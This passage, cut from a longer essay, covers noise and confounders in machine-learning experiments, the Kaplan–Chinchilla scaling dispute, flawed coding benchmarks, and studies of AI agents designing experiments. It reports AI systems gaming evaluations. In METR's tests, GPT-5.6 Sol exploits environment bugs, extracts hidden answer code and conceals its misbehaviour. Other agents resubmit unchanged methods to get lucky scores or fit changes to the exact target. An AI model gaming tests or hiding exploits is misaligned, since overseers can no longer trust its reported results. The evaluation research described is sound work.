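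The experts' rule is less reliable than a proper test but much faster. If the spread they measured is one standard deviation and they know the baseline's average well, a useless change passes about 16 per cent of the time, and a real gain of one standard deviation passes half the time. A proper test would need 16 runs of each version, which at two hours per run would take 64 hours, more than the whole 40-hour budget. Three baseline runs take six hours, and the expert can use them to decide which results to ignore in the remaining 34. An agent can follow the same rule in the same time, and someone could write it into the agent's instructions.

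### What discipline and software can fix

Software can make a run repeat exactly, which helps people find bugs. Exact repetition doesn't make the result more trustworthy, because a score that came from a lucky seed will be the same every time.

Pairing the runs helps more. If both versions use the same seed, data split and test questions, some of the random variation is common to both and cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the difference is 2s²(1 − r), where s is the standard deviation of each version's score and r is the correlation between the paired scores, so at r = 0.75 pairing needs a quarter as many runs for the same precision as unpaired runs with the same s. In the bracket-puzzle experiment, the baseline varied by 0.5 points between seeds and the paired gain by only 0.2. Shared starting weights matter less when the two networks have different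 designs, as Bouthillier and colleagues note, though pairing does no harm.

Varying every random choice between training runs also improves the estimate without extra compute. Researchers often search for hyperparameters once and then repeat only the training. The repeats share any luck in that search, so their errors are correlated. With k repeats of variance V and average correlation c, the average has variance V/k + cV(k − 1)/k, which never falls below cV. At c = 0.5, a hundred repeats are worth only about two independent ones. In Bouthillier and colleagues' tests, changing only the starting weights did no better than this, even on the task where it worked best. On some tasks, also changing the data split, the data order and the other random choices brought the hundred repeats close to the ideal of repeating the hyperparameter search every time. This took 21 hours, against 1,070 for the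 ideal.

More test questions and fresh test data also help, and both are often cheaper than more training. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 new questions removed the average exaggeration, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A less noisy measure may also exist. Allen-Zhu built artificial tasks that each test one skill, such as following a chain of links, because small models show clear differences on them. He reports that early results from larger models agree, but a researcher who uses such tasks has to trust that they represent the abilities she cares about.

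None of these replaces repeated training. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) shows this limit in a study of agents in small grid-world games. Its plan fixed 30 training seeds before any run began, and both network designs used all of them. It separated the variance due to the training seed from the variance due to the game maps and to replaying the same map. Adding maps or replays reduces only the variance from that source. In the bird experiment, ten times as many validation photographs would cut the error from the photographs from 1.2 points to 0.4. If training runs themselves differ by 1 point, the score from a single run would still be uncertain by about 1.1 points, and she would have to train the network about ten times to bring that down to 0.5.

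## Gains caused by something other than the idea tested

Suppose the researcher with the bird photographs has enough processor time to train each version of her network with 50 different seeds, and mirroring still leads by 1.2 points. Chance is now an unlikely explanation. But when she added mirroring, she also updated the library that loads her photographs, and the new release crops them differently. All 50 mirrored runs used the new cropping and all 50 plain runs used the old one, so she has a precise estimate of the combined effect of mirroring and the new cropping, but not of mirroring alone.

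Her result has three parts:

measured gain = effect of the idea + effect of everything else that changed + noise.

A confounder is anything that changed along with the idea and could explain the gain. More runs reduce the noise in a result, but they don't reduce a confounder's effect. Bug-free code doesn't remove it either, since a new library may crop images differently from the old one, exactly as its programmers intended.

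### Old methods with poor settings

A common confounder is unequal tuning. A researcher may try a hundred combinations of hyperparameters for her own method and five for the method she compares it with. Suppose scores vary across combinations with a standard deviation of one point. The best of a hundred will be about 2.5 points above average and the best of five about 1.2, so her method will appear about 1.3 points better even if the two are equally good.

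Metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, shows how this problem can affect a whole field. It is used to find other pictures of the same bird or face, for example. New methods are usually compared with two from 2006, the contrastive loss, which works on pairs of images, and the triplet loss, which works on groups of three. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many papers claimed to improve on the contrastive loss by more than 100 per cent and on the triplet loss by nearly 50 per cent. The low scores for the older methods seem to come partly from a 2016 paper. For a batch of 32 images, its approach would use only 16 of the 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet loss's main hyperparameter to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers cited the low scores instead of running the older methods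 again.

Musgrave and colleagues gave 14 methods the same network and the same 50-step hyperparameter search, then trained each ten times with its best settings. On CUB200, a standard dataset of bird photographs, they measured how often a picture's nearest neighbour showed the same species. The contrastive loss came first with 68.1 per cent, and the methods from 2019 scored between 63.2 and 67.7. On photographs of cars and of products, the best newer method beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 and 3.1 points respectively. The field had made some progress, but far less than published results had suggested.

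Even this comparison favoured some methods. FastAP, a 2019 method, scored lowest on the bird dataset with batches of 32 images but matched the others with batches of 256.

*Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) had already suggested that improper comparisons were hiding the true ranking of these methods. Outside metric learning, most of the Transformer modifications that Narang and colleagues retested in 2021 also failed to improve performance.

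### Bundled changes, hidden details and leaked tests

Metric learning papers also changed several things at once. A widely cited 2017 paper reported large gains for a new method, but the new method ran on a network called ResNet50 and the competing methods ran on the older GoogleNet. Musgrave and colleagues scored both networks before any metric learning. ResNet50 already led by 7.6 points on the bird dataset, 9.6 on the car dataset and 7.7 on the product dataset, so much of the gain probably came from the network.

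The usual remedy is an ablation, in which the researcher removes one change, retrains and sees how much of the gain disappears. For a package of five changes, she needs six versions, the full package and five that each lack a different change. This is enough only if the changes don't affect each other. If two of them fix the same weakness, removing either one makes little difference, so both look useless. Testing every combination takes 32 versions, each trained several times.

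Some confounders never appear in the paper. The published code of a 2019 method froze some of the network's parameters during training, which, according to a comment in the code, raised the score on the bird photographs by 2 points. The paper doesn't mention this, so anyone who reimplemented the method from the paper would have got a lower score and might have blamed the idea.

Test data can also leak into the research. Most papers in this field used no validation set. They measured the test score at regular intervals during training and reported the highest value. The bird researcher would make a similar mistake if her 10,000 photographs included several shots of the same bird taken seconds apart, with some in the training set and others in the test set. The network could then score well by remembering individual birds. New seeds would not reveal this, because the duplicates would help every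 run.

A fifth confounder is a score that depends on something other than what the researcher cares about. Many metric learning papers reported normalized mutual information, which compares the groups a program finds among the images with the true classes. This measure tends to be high when there are many classes. Untrained networks with random parameters scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 on the product photographs, which have about 20,000 classes, and at most 24 on the birds, which have about 200.

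### Two rules for spending compute

The most expensive known case is about how to split a fixed amount of compute between a larger language model and more training text. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of model parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute^0.73 and the best number of tokens as compute^0.27. With 100 times the compute, that would mean training a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that both exponents are about 0.5, so the same increase in compute should go to a model about 10 times as large and about 10 times as much text.

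Meanwhile, companies had built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using about the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher.

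We can estimate the cost of the older advice from the same form of loss formula that Lourie and colleagues used. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a version that Epoch AI refitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' data:

loss = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The last column of the table shows how much compute each model used, relative to what the best division would have needed for the same loss.

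| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute used relative to the best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.6 times |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2 times |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 3 times |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 time |

By this estimate, half of Gopher's compute was wasted. The figures are rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the models discussed here are much larger.

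### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues used one very long schedule for all their models. The learning rate had therefore hardly fallen when they measured the loss early in training, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. The explanation was plausible, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent.

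Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs. They started with a setup close to the one from 2020 and corrected it step by step, measuring the exponent for model size each time. These are their results on one of two collections of web text:

| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
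| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the batch size and optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

The schedule made little difference, and the last setup reached Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent without lowering the learning rate at all.

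The largest step came from how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and compute. A language model has an embedding table, with a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and an output layer of the same size that turns its results into a score for each token. Kaplan and colleagues left both out because models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single curve. But the output layer uses compute, and leaving it out made the compute estimate about 10 per cent too low for the larger models in Porian and colleagues' tests and about 90 per cent too low for the smallest.

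This raises the exponent because the table grows more slowly than the rest of the network. The table grows in proportion to the network's width, while the rest grows as the number of layers times the width squared, or as the width cubed if the number of layers increases in proportion to the width. The table therefore grows as the cube root of N, the number of parameters in the rest of the network. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right that the best number of tokens is proportional to the total number of parameters, then in a tiny model, where nearly all the parameters are in the table, the best number of tokens grows as N^(1/3). The compute that Kaplan and colleagues counted is proportional to N × N^(1/3) = N^(4/3), so N grows as compute^0.75, very close to their 0.73.

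Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for models of the sizes used in 2020. Leaving out the embedding parameters, they got exponents of 0.74 and 0.78, depending on the constants. They then trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 counting all the parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings.

The other causes also concern small models. Training programs usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start, during a warm-up. Kaplan and colleagues' warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models would have reached their optimal amount of training before it ended, so they needed extra text to get past it. The batches were also so large that small models trained with little compute received only a few hundred updates. Kaplan and colleagues knew about the batch-size problem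 and corrected for it, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73.

None of these causes was a bug. The reproduction of the 2020 setup gave a 95 per cent interval of 0.82 to 0.85, and its fitted power law explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the points, slightly more than the 99.7 per cent in the corrected experiment. Neither the narrow interval nor the close fit indicated that the answer was wrong.

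Later work mostly supports the 2022 rule. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately added errors to the models' parameter counts and found that the main results held up even when the errors were sizable. Additive and systematic errors did the most damage, and leaving out an embedding table is an error of that type. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula for the loss, which had lower errors than Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in most of its tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the old explanation that the disagreement came from Kaplan and colleagues' use of early, unfinished training, although Porian and colleagues had traced most of the disagreement to other causes.

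### Scores that depend on a judgment

In 2026 two organisations encountered confounders while measuring finished models. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks to estimate its 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

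| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

*GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives widely different figures for the model. The lowest puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, and the highest is more than twenty times as long.

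Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, counting it as success assumes that it would have solved the task anyway, and discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample. Discarding them also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show which assumption is right. METR could close the loopholes and test again, but it would first have to find them all. It calls none of the three figures robust, and it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

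Better code would help here, because some of the cheating exploited bugs. It would not settle how to count a forbidden shortcut that works.

The second case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that many companies used to report progress. It consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to fix a reported fault, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent).

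The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one implementation. One test loaded a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI had chosen problems that were difficult for models, so the 59.4 per cent of audited problems that were flawed is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6 per cent, and the best score at the time was 80.9.

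Although the flawed tests make models look worse, leaked solutions make them look better. The problems and their solutions are public, so companies can train on them without meaning to. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a setting from the project's release notes that the tests required but the problem description did not. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. A one-point rise on this benchmark could therefore come from better programming or from better memory of the solutions.

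### What agents can take over

Much of the work of removing confounders is routine, and an agent can do it. It can run the six versions of an ablation, give the old method as many tuning runs as the new one, and compare a paper's description with its published code. That comparison would have revealed the unreported 2 points in the metric learning paper. Researchers often skip these checks because they are tedious, so having agents do them should improve the average experiment.

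Hyperparameter searches still take compute. Porian and colleagues' search took about 1.3 times as much as one of their less compute-intensive scaling experiments. They worked out afterwards that searching on models of at most 57 million parameters, with a simple rule for one of the settings, would have given similar values with about a fourteenth of the compute. An agent with good judgment might have guessed that in advance.

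OpenAI's audits give some evidence about what models can already do. GPT-5 searched for leaked solutions, changing its approach as it went, and other models labelled the results. OpenAI's staff still checked the published examples by hand, and the company says that finding the faulty tests took several large campaigns of human labelling. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but audited it too after the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In that audit, an automated pipeline read the models' attempts and the records of their failures, and flagged tasks that were probably faulty.

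In these audits, people had already named the suspected problem, such as a leaked solution or a test that is too strict, and the models searched for instances of it. The scaling law case was harder because nobody had yet suspected the main cause. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a cause for the disagreement, but it turned out to be minor. Pearce and Song found the main cause using only what the two papers had published, then trained their tiny models as a check. Their answer came two years after the second paper, although anyone with both papers could have done the calculation in 2022.

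Faster code would not have shortened those two years, because the main cause could be found without running any code. Someone had to ask whether the way parameters were counted could change the shape of the curve. An AI system that thinks of such explanations could do this too, and much of the work would need no training runs.

Agents can also add confounders. An agent told to raise a validation score may make a real improvement, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring program, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. METR also reports that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. A researcher who delegates both the experiment and the audit to copies of the same model therefore also has to rule out the possibility that the gain came from an exploit the copies concealed.

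## Designing experiments for a problem already chosen

Every check on a result takes chip time. If the researcher with the bird photographs trains both versions of her network ten times and tunes them with equal care, she can trust her answer about mirroring, but she will test fewer ideas before her budget runs out. If she skips these checks, she will build on some ideas that don't work. TasteVal tests how well AI models and human experts make this tradeoff, choose a first experiment, stop hopeless runs and work out what a surprising result means.

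### One attempt at a task

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks for the benchmark, including choosing training text, training and fine-tuning language models, and making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that no company can train a model on them, but they published one task that they left out of the benchmark. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the model's loss on clean text, averaged over the languages, so Zulu, with 12 million tokens in the pool, counts as much as Mandarin, with 1.47 billion.

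The model or human expert being tested plays the Researcher, who only describes experiments in words. The Coder, an agent that runs them on one H100, is Claude Opus 4.8 in every attempt. Differences between attempts should therefore come from the Researcher's judgment. One monitoring model sends back any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects any Coder reports that contain advice.

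In the published example, the Researcher first asks for an equal share of each language, without any cleaning. Each share is about 55.5 million tokens, so the Zulu documents have to appear four or five times. The Researcher can then judge every later filter against the resulting loss for each language.

An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The chip runs one experiment at a time, and only the hours when it is busy count towards the 40. The Researcher sees the validation scores, then nominates one solution, whose hidden test score is the final result.

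The 24 human experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours on the literature beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each model's result is based on all six of its attempts per task. The study therefore compares a model's typical attempt with the best of about three people.

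### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores. In their example, the expert ends at 1 and the model at 1.5, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0. The model passed 1 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. A weaker model might end at a score that the expert had passed after 4 hours, which gives 4/40 = 0.1. They take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1. For models far from the experts' level, they measure against GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5 instead and convert the result.

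Because the experiments run one after another, a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time on half as many chips.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95 per cent interval | Final score relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
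| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1 | | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.24 | 0.37 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. They also don't account for variation among experts, because the calculation resamples the tasks and the models' attempts but keeps the experts' curves fixed. Three other experts might have set a higher or lower baseline.

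Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

### Why final scores grew more slowly

The final scores in the last column have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Both trends come from the same attempts, and diminishing returns can explain the difference. Almost any sensible experiment raises the score early in an attempt, but later ones add less, so a small lead at the end represents many hours of work.

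If the score grows as the fifth root of compute, doubling either the compute or the researcher's efficiency raises the score by about 15 per cent. If her efficiency doubles every 3 months, her final score doubles after five doublings, or 15 months, close to the measured 14.6.

The table also suggests a flattening curve. Between o1 and Opus 4.5, both measures rose about 1.7 times. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose 1.6 times. Some of the acceleration since December 2025 may come from the shape of the curve, because steady progress in scores looks like faster progress in hours once the models reach the flat part. The hours saved still help a laboratory that is short of chips, but the 3-month figure is weak evidence that models' ability to design experiments suddenly began improving faster.

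The multiplier also does not account for cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, mostly for labor at $119 an hour. For the price of one expert attempt, a laboratory could run about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 and keep the best.

### Known ingredients, missing scores and extra thinking

The models got these results with ideas that other people had published. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5, with web access, sort 540 final submissions by 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe with adjusted settings, "composed" ones combined published parts in a new way, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one part, and "invented" ones had at least one part with no precedent.

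None of the 540 experiments was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 others from the most efficient tenth of the attempts. Composed submissions were the majority wherever the compute multiplier was 0.5 or more. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent were composed, 20 per cent tuned and 8 per cent modified, so none was invented either.

The lack of inventions among the experts' submissions is weak evidence, because there were only 24. Even if one expert submission in nine were an invention, a set of 24 would contain none about 6 per cent of the time. A person with 40 hours to raise a score also has little reason to risk trying a new idea. The labels suggest that these tasks reward skilful combination of known parts, but they don't show what models would do on a problem that needs more than that.

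In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method on four of the tasks, and told the Researcher only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, though with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Both models made their own test sets in almost every attempt. Opus 5 often built them from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. The experts had access to the score, so it is unknown how much its absence would have slowed them.

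Extra thinking seems to help. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working while an experiment ran, until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to write down numerical predictions before results arrived and to list the conditions under which it would cancel a run. This made it 1.38 times as efficient as at maximum effort and cost 53 per cent more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes the possibility of no gain. If the gain is real, it is a small direct measurement of how far thinking can replace chips, which Epoch AI and Davidson had to estimate from data on factories and from judgment.

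The best models also proposed fewer experiments than the experts, 22 to 25 per attempt against 49, and cancelled fewer of them. Fable 5.1 packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea midway, while experts usually changed one thing at a time.

### Where the benchmark is easier than research

Jaffe and Sherburn give several reasons their multipliers may be too high for research at the leading companies. Their tasks come with a reliable score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute, and every experiment fits on one chip. They require no coordination with other agents, and someone else has already chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn add that progress so far has come from tuning and moderately difficult adaptation, so it may slow if further gains need deeper ideas.

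Other limitations suggest that models could do better than these results show. The researchers made little effort to get the best out of the models, and companies may not yet train models specifically for experimental taste.

They also put their trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, in which better taste can by itself make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. The share of simulations in which this happened rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The calculation assumes that problem choice improves as fast as experimental taste, but TasteVal doesn't measure problem choice.

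### Agents that look for training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents run the whole experimental loop, including writing the code. The agents worked on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each behaviour, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. It then read the other agents' results and tried again.

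The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that failed to improve on even one benchmark therefore scored zero, and one that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified regardless of its score.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic, which employed two of the three researchers who ran the study.

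This comparison is weak evidence about who has better taste. The researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents had about 150 scored tries per behaviour. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. Chen and colleagues make both points. The agents' leading methods did beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no agent had seen, so the gains were not only luck. That check did not include the human ideas.

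Chen and colleagues also tested the value of taste more directly. They gave each of 30 new sets of agents one human idea to implement and improve, with instructions to drop it if something else clearly worked better. Another 30 sets chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so an expert's opening idea apparently adds little on such problems once agents can test hundreds of variations, each taking half an hour.

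The agents searched narrowly. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as novel, the winning method did much better on power seeking in a separate conversational test and worse on sycophancy. The people who set up the problem still made one very important decision, to use several benchmarks, because the gains did not generalize when agents worked on only one.

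Some agents also exploited noise on purpose. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

### The budget at which people catch up

An agent that does well in 40 hours may have nothing left to try after 400. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

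METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that cutting the time by a further 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Most of that work goes into ideas that fail. One contributor said he had been limited more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of compute, which is plausible when a run takes two minutes.

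Agents then started from a version that took about 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 each for model usage and chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizon is zero. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
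|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in one uncertain estimate changes the Opus 4.8 horizon more than a hundredfold, so the numbers are of little use on their own. The contest maintainer's review of the agents' changes is more informative. He would have accepted about 70 per cent of their ideas, and he singled out GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. But he called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models than what people often contribute. He rejected a few as fitted to the exact target, including one that stopped training as soon as the loss reached it.

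These results are already dated. The news site The Decoder pointed out that they omit Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models in a related contest over the optimizer alone. By the company's measure, Fable 5 closed 81.7 per cent of the gap and Opus 4.8 closed 39.4 per cent. Fable 5 ran for almost nine days and was still improving after the first day.

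On four TasteVal tasks, Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts at lower cost across the budgets Jaffe and Sherburn observed. The two curves never crossed, so the model has no expenditure horizon on those tasks.

### Low and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why agents might race ahead and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them slowly, and an agent can reach only the low ones, but much faster. The share of apples left is

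λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H),

where λ is the share within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and the agent finds apples ten times as fast as a person for the same money (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000).

| Spent | Apples left by a person alone | Apples left by an agent alone |
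|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90% | 62% |
| $5,000 | 61% | 40% |
| $9,200 | 40% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 14% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon is $9,200. A second agent would add almost nothing, because it would search the same branches as the first. The cheapest plan is to spend about $2,600 on the agent and everything after that on people. Progress then jumps with each new generation of models, but soon slows until another generation can get further.

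Cunningham and Shetty count the agents' contributions to the speedrun as shallow improvements, their term for changes such as lowering one numerical limit from 30 to 15. Their examples of deep improvements include the Muon optimizer, which came out of the speedrun, cut its training time by 21 per cent and has since been used to train much larger models.

There is little evidence for that last judgment. In April METR (2026) classified the 77 records set up to March and found four credited to AI agents, all shallow or moderate changes built on existing techniques. But only a third of the records since January 2025 rested on an invention, so four human records picked at random from that period would include no inventions about a fifth of the time. METR also concludes that four cases are too few to settle the question. Shallow and moderate changes also account for most of the speedrun's gains,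 about 21 of its 31-fold speed-up.

Cunningham and Shetty's model defines a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so a stalled agent always fits the model after the fact. To predict a stall, a researcher would need to know λ for her problem in advance. The model also assumes that people find high and low apples equally easily. If people pick the low ones first, a problem they have worked on for two years will have fewer left for agents than a new one. That may partly explain why agents managed only 1 to 1.5 per cent on the speedrun but did so well on TasteVal's fresh tasks, though the best AI models on TasteVal were also newer.

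### What is still out of reach

Experimental taste is now within reach of AI systems when a problem has a trustworthy score, its runs finish within hours on one chip, and a good solution can come from published parts. On such problems, the best model, Opus 5.5, needs roughly 17 hours of chip time to get as far as the best of about three experts did in 40. The difficulty is still essential in Brooks's sense, because the model has to run those 17 hours of experiments.

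The case is weaker when nobody has supplied a good score. Opus 5 lost about half its efficiency without one, although people might lose as much. The risk is greatest where nobody can easily check the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to check, and that agents and their supervisors could both miss systematic errors in results that look convincing. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours with existing benchmarks partly to avoid this problem.

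No public comparison covers experiments that take weeks on thousands of chips. An agent running such experiments would get perhaps five rounds instead of 150 and could not make up for a poor choice by trying many others.

Agents' ability to find deep ideas is the hardest to judge. People have found several such ideas during the speedrun, and METR credits none to an agent. But finding them took many contributors almost two years, with an unknown number of failed attempts, while the longest of these agent runs lasted days. A fair test would start agents from an early version of a contest, keep later discoveries out of their training data, and give them as many tries as the people had.

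## Choosing which problem to work on

People set the speedrun's goal before any agent started, but a researcher starting a new project has to set the goal herself. The researcher with the bird photographs can use her validation score to check whether mirroring them helps, but she has no score for whether she should have spent the month finding out why the network confuses two species of warbler.

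Feedback on problem choice comes much more slowly than feedback on experimental taste. A bad learning rate shows up within hours, but a researcher may not discover that her question was bad until she has finished the work and nobody uses it. Even then, she doesn't know whether another question would have been better. The value of her question also depends on other people. If another group publishes the same comparison first, hers adds little, even if her experiment is sound. A gain of 1.2 points on common birds may be useless to people who want a network for counting rare owls.

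### Important problems and ways to attack them

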